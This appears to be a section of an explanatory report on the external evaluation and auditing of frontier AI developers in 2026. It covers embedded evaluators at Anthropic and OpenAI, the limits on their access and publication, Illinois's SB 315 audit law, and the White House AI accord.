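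Anthropic gives less trusted evaluators less freedom. At the lowest of its three levels, organisations such as the biosafety group SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the same laboratory.

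OpenAI's version gives assessors less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

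Apollo Research has six people and four months for its assessment. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. What the assessments cover matters even more to rivals. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Competitors can't learn from even a good assessment of a model's behavior whether the developer skipped a test or cut its safety team.

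Short visits also limit what evaluators can find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

Having more evaluators would help most if they checked one another's work, as the two witnesses do in the repeated games, but OpenAI's assessors mostly study separate questions.

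Comparing companies' safety work requires someone who has seen it at more than one of them. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. This would protect trade secrets, but it could leave nobody able to tell which company had fallen behind on safety.

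### Audits and the White House accord

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring outside checks. On 6 July 2026, its governor signed Senate Bill 315, which will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year. The main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

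As of December 2026, developers have no Illinois audits of their rivals to read. The state's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will then prohibit material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its own framework. Audits and incident reports become compulsory a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

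Even then, rivals will see only redacted summaries, while the full audits go to a state agency and the attorney general. Developers will also have to report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* notes that these periods begin when the developer has reason to believe such an incident has occurred, so a developer that takes two months to notice an incident could still report it on time.

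The law therefore helps a regulator punish offenders more than it helps rivals retaliate. It also covers risks from internal use, which outsiders rarely see. Developers will have to send the state agency regular summaries of their assessments of those risks, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. But the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of $500 million, and $3 million for later ones. The fine alone would hardly deter a company that expected to gain a large market by skipping tests.

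The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to maintain internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, single-page document. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass their audits after very different amounts of work.

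On 3 December, officials met representatives of the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at the meeting to form their internal teams and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who receives the findings |
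|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access granted in October | The public, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | First agreements signed in November | OpenAI, and the public after redactions |
| Illinois audits | Required from January 2028 | The state, and the public in summary |
| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December | The company's own board committee |

Rivals can't learn about a company's safety investment from reports to its board unless the company or auditor publishes them. The accord could still help indirectly. Its signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and audits would be easier to compare if they all measured the same things. Some members of Congress have proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models, but the proposal had not become law by mid-November.

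All six signatories are American, so the accord doesn't help them observe Chinese developers. The Illinois law covers any large developer whose models people in Illinois can use, but the state would have trouble enforcing an audit in China.
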